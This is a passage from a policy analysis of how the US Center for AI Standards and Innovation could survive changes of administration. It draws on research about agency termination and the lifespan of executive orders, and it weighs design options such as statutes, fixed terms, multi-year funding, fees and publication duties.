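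The British way of funding the institute depends on parliamentary government. A prime minister normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, which last rejected a government's spending request in 1919. So once the Treasury agrees to fund a unit, the money is almost certain to come. An American president can propose a larger budget for CAISI, but Congress can refuse the increase.

Congress could copy most of the EU's powers to demand information from AI companies and test their models. These powers would work better in the United States in one respect, because most of the companies, their engineers and their computers are there. OpenAI and Anthropic already have to report serious incidents to the EU, but no federal law requires them to report the same incidents to the US government.

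The Commission's power to impose fines on its own authority would be harder to copy in the United States. The Commission decides on a fine first, and the company can then challenge it in the EU's courts. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks penalties for fraud. Congress could try to write an AI law that avoids this requirement, but letting an agency ask a court for the fine would be safer.

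The Commerce Secretary could appoint a panel like the EU's under existing law, with company representatives on a separate committee. Only Congress could give the panel's warnings a fixed legal effect, such as requiring CAISI to test a model within 30 days.

Japan's arrangement needs no new powers, and the interdepartmental TRAINS Taskforce already resembles it. Japan's experience suggests agreeing in advance which computers the members will use, who may see each kind of file, and who decides when the departments disagree.

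## What makes such a programme survive a change of administration?

The British institute survived a change of government in 2024 and the American one in 2025, although neither had a statutory basis. The next American president takes office on 20 January 2029. Political scientists have counted how often federal agencies, programmes and executive orders outlast their creators. These counts are useful, but they mostly cover formal endings, and a small technical office can lose its influence long before anyone closes it.

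### How often agencies end

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, tested the common belief that government agencies last forever. He compared the organisations inside executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of roughly 175 on the first list, 27 had disappeared, or about 15% in fifty years. His method missed short-lived bodies that were both created and closed between those two dates.

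In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the government's official manual to track 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, year by year. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article gives 62%.

Lewis then estimated what changes an agency's hazard, meaning the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. He found that:

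- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67%.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress.
- When control of both had passed from one party to the other since the agency's creation, the risk more than tripled.
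- Having a separate line in the budget, his measure of size, made no clear difference.

To illustrate the first two ratios, suppose an office created by a cabinet secretary has a 6% chance of ending in any year while the same party holds the presidency. The 6% is invented, and the rest follows from Lewis's ratios.

| Chance of lasting four years | President from the same party | President from the other party |
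|---|---|---|
| Created by executive decision | 78% | 66% |
| Created by statute | 89% | 81% |

On these figures, having a statute helps slightly more than having a friendly president. Some of that advantage may come from existing support, because Congress tends to pass laws for bodies that already have plenty of supporters, who would have helped them survive anyway. Lewis controlled for war, unemployment and size, among other things, but not for this support.

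His results also apply only loosely to an office like CAISI. He left out advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual. He didn't count a change of name as an ending, so the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI but stayed inside NIST, would have counted as surviving.

An agency that counts as ended in his data can also have much of its work continue elsewhere. In 1995 Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency in the same round of cuts, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Much of CAISI's programme could survive the office's closure if its testers moved to the Energy Department as a group.

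Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed programmes instead of agencies. They found that Congress often restructured or ended federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. A programme was most at risk when the parties' strength in Congress differed greatly from when the programme began. They also tracked funding, so their work is more informative than Lewis's about programmes that shrink. But CAISI has few beneficiaries like the states, companies and individuals who receive money from many domestic programmes and will lobby to keep it.

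### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used the same kind of survival analysis on executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that how long an order lasts depends on its own features and on the later political climate. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated her analysis and extended it to January 2021, with nearly 6,500 orders.

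About 74% of the non-ceremonial executive orders have never been revoked. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who issued the order had governed with a friendly Congress.

Later presidents can weaken an order by amending it as well as by revoking it. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later revoked 31% of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and revoked or otherwise changed half.

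These averages include many orders that no successor cared about, but Biden's AI order was a campaign issue and lasted less than 15 months. Long-standing orders can also be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky cited President Clinton's order on environmental justice as one that had outlasted presidents who opposed the work. Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year after their article appeared.

The study's main finding is that presidents revoked 21% of orders that do something physical or hard to undo, such as selling land, moving equipment or assigning property to a purpose, compared with 30% of other orders. One order from the 1940s set aside land in Nevada for target practice, and years of bombing left it fit for few other uses. An AI programme could gain some of the same protection from a secure testing building at a national laboratory. A new president could still leave the building empty,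 but the next one wouldn't have to start from nothing. Executive Order 14409 mostly sets up procedures, so it belongs to the group that presidents revoke more often.

### Designing a body to last

*Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (Lewis, 2003) examines how politicians insulate agencies from presidential control. A detailed statute leaves a president less room to reinterpret an agency's mandate. A fixed term makes an official harder to replace, and a limit on how many members may come from one party restricts the choice of successor. Congress can also let an agency skip the White House's budget review or exempt it from the president's power to reorganise departments.

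Politicians insulate an agency from presidential control because they expect to lose power, but the opponents who replace them can repeal the law. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, concludes that a statute alone is not enough. He found that insulated agencies created between 1946 and 1997 lasted significantly longer than others. He argues that they last because presidents can't pull them far from what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end them.

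In 1938, Senator Harry Truman argued on practical grounds for an independent commission to regulate the country's waterways, saying, "Transportation should be no political football."

Bodies created by executive decision rarely get this protection. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, examined 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by administrative action were significantly less insulated than those created by law. CAISI fits this pattern, since its director has no fixed term and its mission came from an announcement.

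All this evidence comes from a period when presidents mostly accepted limits on their control of agencies. In February 2025 Trump ordered most independent agencies to submit their proposed rules for White House review, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). If insulation now restrains presidents less, it may also do less to prolong an agency's life than it did before 1997.

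### Three offices with different legal foundations

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members technical advice. By the 1990s the office cost about $22 million a year. Its board included six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics also said the Office of Technology Assessment's reports took too long and duplicated other people's work. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save the office, but Congress provided only enough money to close it, and it shut in September 1995. Clinton was president throughout, so a change of majority in Congress was enough to end the office without a change of administration.

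The office's founding law is still in force, but the office still has no staff after 31 years. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out.

No statute established the White House's directorate for global health security. President Obama set it up on the National Security Council staff after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and President Trump kept it at first. In May 2018 Trump's new national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved it and moved much of its work to a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Timothy Ziemer, who had led the global health directorate, left the White House.

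Tim Morrison, who later ran the combined directorate, argued that combining related work had strengthened it. Nobody can know whether a separate office would have improved the response to Covid-19. Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 as easily as Bolton had dissolved it, and brought back Beth Cameron, who had led it under Obama.

Congress then tried to create a more permanent body, passing a law in December 2022 that set up the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, also in the White House. The measure came from Patty Murray, a Democratic senator, and Richard Burr, a Republican who retired from the Senate a few days after it became law. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general.

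When Trump returned in 2025, he didn't appoint a new director, and within months the office had almost no staff. He didn't need Congress to repeal the law. A future president can still use that law to staff the office, but in the meantime the office hasn't produced any work on pandemics.

### Five ways a programme can end or shrink

These cases, together with CAISI's own history, suggest five separate dangers.

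| What happens | Who can do it | Example | What a statute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Whoever created the body, or Congress | Global health directorate, 2018 | Officials can't lawfully close it; Congress still can |
| Defunding | Congress, or officials who withhold money | Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Nothing, unless it also provides money |
| Vacancy | The president or a department head | Pandemic office, 2025 | Little, though it can name someone to act as director |
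| New mission | The department head | CAISI, 2025 | Officials can't lawfully drop duties that the law lists, but can add others |
| Exclusion from decisions | The president and senior officials | CAISI and the Gold Eagle programme, 2026 | It can require consultation, but officials can ignore the advice |

Abolition by officials is the only one of the five that an ordinary founding statute clearly forbids, and even that protection depends on whether someone enforces it. A 1998 law gave the foreign aid agency USAID independent status. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed most of its staff and moved what was left into the State Department, although Congress had not passed a law abolishing it.

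A statute gives opponents of cuts to a programme a legal basis to sue. In 1947 Congress created the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labour disputes. According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, cuts in 2025 eliminated 95% of its staff. A group of states sued, and that May a federal judge ordered the administration to reverse the cuts.

CAISI would have more trouble finding someone to sue on its behalf. Anyone who sues must normally show that the government's action harmed them. The states could point to services they had lost, but nobody outside government is entitled to CAISI's tests. Its staff could also have found other jobs by the time a judge ruled, since AI companies would be eager to hire them.

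A vacancy stops work fastest at a body with no permanent staff, as it did at the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. A new mission does less damage if the same people keep running the same tests, as they did at the British institute when it became the AI Security Institute. Exclusion is the hardest of the five to detect, because the office still has its budget and staff and may even publish good work.

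### Writing the office into law

The bills to codify CAISI would protect it from a Commerce Secretary who wanted to close it. Any further protection would depend on their wording. If the law provides only that "there shall be a center for AI standards", a secretary could assign its staff to write technical standards for chatbots and stop testing models. If the law also requires the centre to test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, stopping those tests would be illegal.

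A law can also be too detailed. A fixed computing threshold like the one in Biden's order, for example, could miss small models that are good at hacking. It would be safer for Congress to list the dangers the centre must cover and let its staff choose the models and methods.

### A director with a fixed term

A term of five or six years would let a director stay through an election, but a term alone doesn't stop a president from dismissing the director sooner. The Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who runs the office that measures unemployment, has a four-year term by law. On 1 August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, about 18 months into her term.

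Congress could also bar officials from removing the director except for neglect or misconduct, though courts may not accept this protection for every kind of post. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck it down for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. The court has previously allowed Congress to protect some lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head, and a CAISI director inside NIST would more closely resemble those officials.

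These measures depend on someone holding the director's post. CAISI has had only an acting director since July 2026. To prevent a long vacancy, the law could make the centre's most senior career scientist acting director whenever the post is empty. An administration could still ignore that person, but it couldn't use the vacancy to install a political appointee.

### Multi-year money

Most federal offices depend on money that expires each September. If Congress instead gave CAISI money in 2027 to spend over three fiscal years, the centre could pay its testers until September 2030, well past the next inauguration. It could also sign longer contracts for computing and wouldn't have to stop work whenever Congress missed a budget deadline.

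The money Congress approves still has to reach the office. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money could expire before Congress acted. The Supreme Court let him keep most of it frozen.

Secure funding protects an office from outsiders better than from its own director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has more secure funding than anyone has proposed for CAISI, because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve without asking Congress each year. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't take its next payment.

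### Fee income

The Great American AI Act would let CAISI charge developers fees, making it less dependent on appropriations, but Congress could still divert the money. The patent office, also part of the Commerce Department, charges inventors fees that are meant to pay for its work. For years Congress let it spend only part of what it collected and used hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. To avoid this, the law would need a clause letting CAISI keep and spend its fees without an annual appropriation.

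Fees can also give people a reason to defend a programme. An inventor who has paid for a patent application will complain if nobody examines it. A developer that needed something from CAISI, such as a licence for its auditor, would have a similar reason to defend it. A developer has much less reason to complain if voluntary testing is cancelled along with its fees.

With only about five large developers, each would pay a large share of the fees. If one refused to pay or went out of business, the centre might have to lay off testers. A small reserve fund would reduce that risk, and Congress could set the fees in law so that developers couldn't bargain over them.

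### A duty to publish

A publication deadline is the best protection against the less visible threats to a programme, because outsiders can see when an office misses it. Since 1990, US law has required a national assessment of climate change at least every four years. When George W. Bush's administration fell behind, environmental groups sued. In 2007 a judge ordered the government to produce the assessment, and it appeared the following year.

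An administration can still get around the duty, because a court can order officials to publish a report but can't easily ensure that it is good. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteer authors working on the next assessment required by the same law.

Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary within 60 days of a frontier model's release. If CAISI had tested the model, the summary would give the main scores, what the testers couldn't check and any disagreement among them. Dangerous details would go to the intelligence committees in a classified annex. In June 2026, officials reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing. Such a law would have made that order illegal. A missing summary would also alert Congress to a vacancy or a lack of money, and reporters could discover the problem without an unnamed source.

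A duty to publish a summary may lead companies to share less information. The effect would probably be smaller if they could check the summary for trade secrets before publication, without a right to change the findings.

### Allies in both parties

An office with supporters in both parties has someone to defend it whoever wins. Lewis found that agencies faced the lowest risk of termination under divided government, when their supporters are more likely to control either the White House or Congress. CAISI will be under divided government from January 2027, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. If Democrats then win the White House and keep Congress in 2028, it will face the more dangerous combination of unified government and a new president.

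Having backers from both parties is a poor guide to how strong a programme's support is. The Office of Technology Assessment had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats on its board and still lost its funding. The pandemic office lost one of its two main Senate sponsors before it opened. An alliance is more durable when each side has its own reasons for wanting the work and when it includes members of the committees that fund it.

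CAISI arguably has that sort of alliance. Democrats created it and Republicans kept it, and its supporters want different things from it, such as help for industry regulators or standards for dangerous models. A Democratic president in 2029 could reasonably treat it as either party's creation. But the support is mostly for testing and standards, and might not extend to an office that could block a model's release.

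### Should a new administration be able to change it?

Some people oppose these protections. Voters choose a president partly to change what the government does, and officials whom the president can't direct may frustrate that choice. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Restoring Accountability to Policy Influencing Positions* (2025) prints the Trump administration's version of this argument, that the Constitution gives the president "sole and exclusive authority over the executive branch".

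Someone who dislikes Trump's use of that argument can still worry about the problem behind it. Lewis points out that if the agencies that last longest are those presidents control least, each new president inherits a government that is harder to manage. The public will still blame the president when it performs badly.

There are good reasons to change an AI office in particular. The AI Safety Institute was not separately assigned to compare American models with Chinese ones, and a new administration could reasonably consider that a mistake. The science also changes quickly, so a law that protected the tests used in 2024 could leave staff measuring skills that every model now has.

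A law that insulates an office from political change also preserves the mission the office has when the law passes. If Congress had written CAISI's June 2025 task list into law, a Democratic president in 2029 would have to keep an office that opposes "burdensome" foreign rules. People who want to protect CAISI from the next administration should consider whether they want its present instructions to last until 2035.

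Official statistics offer a workable compromise. A president may set economic policy but isn't supposed to interfere with the reported unemployment rate, which is why economists of both parties criticised the dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics. Similarly, a new administration could decide how much to spend on AI testing, which dangers to add and whether to act on a result, but the law would stop it from altering a finding or hiding one that the public should see.

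The boundary isn't always clear. An administration that doesn't want bad news about biological weapons could leave biology out of the tests, leaving no finding to hide. That is a reason for Congress to set a short list of subjects the centre must always cover.

Congress could also set the law to expire unless renewed, so that an office that has outlived its purpose doesn't continue by default. But an expiry date also gives opponents a chance to end the office. If the law expired in early 2029, a new president and Congress could let the office close in their first months by doing nothing. If it expired in 2031, they would have two years to see the office's work first.
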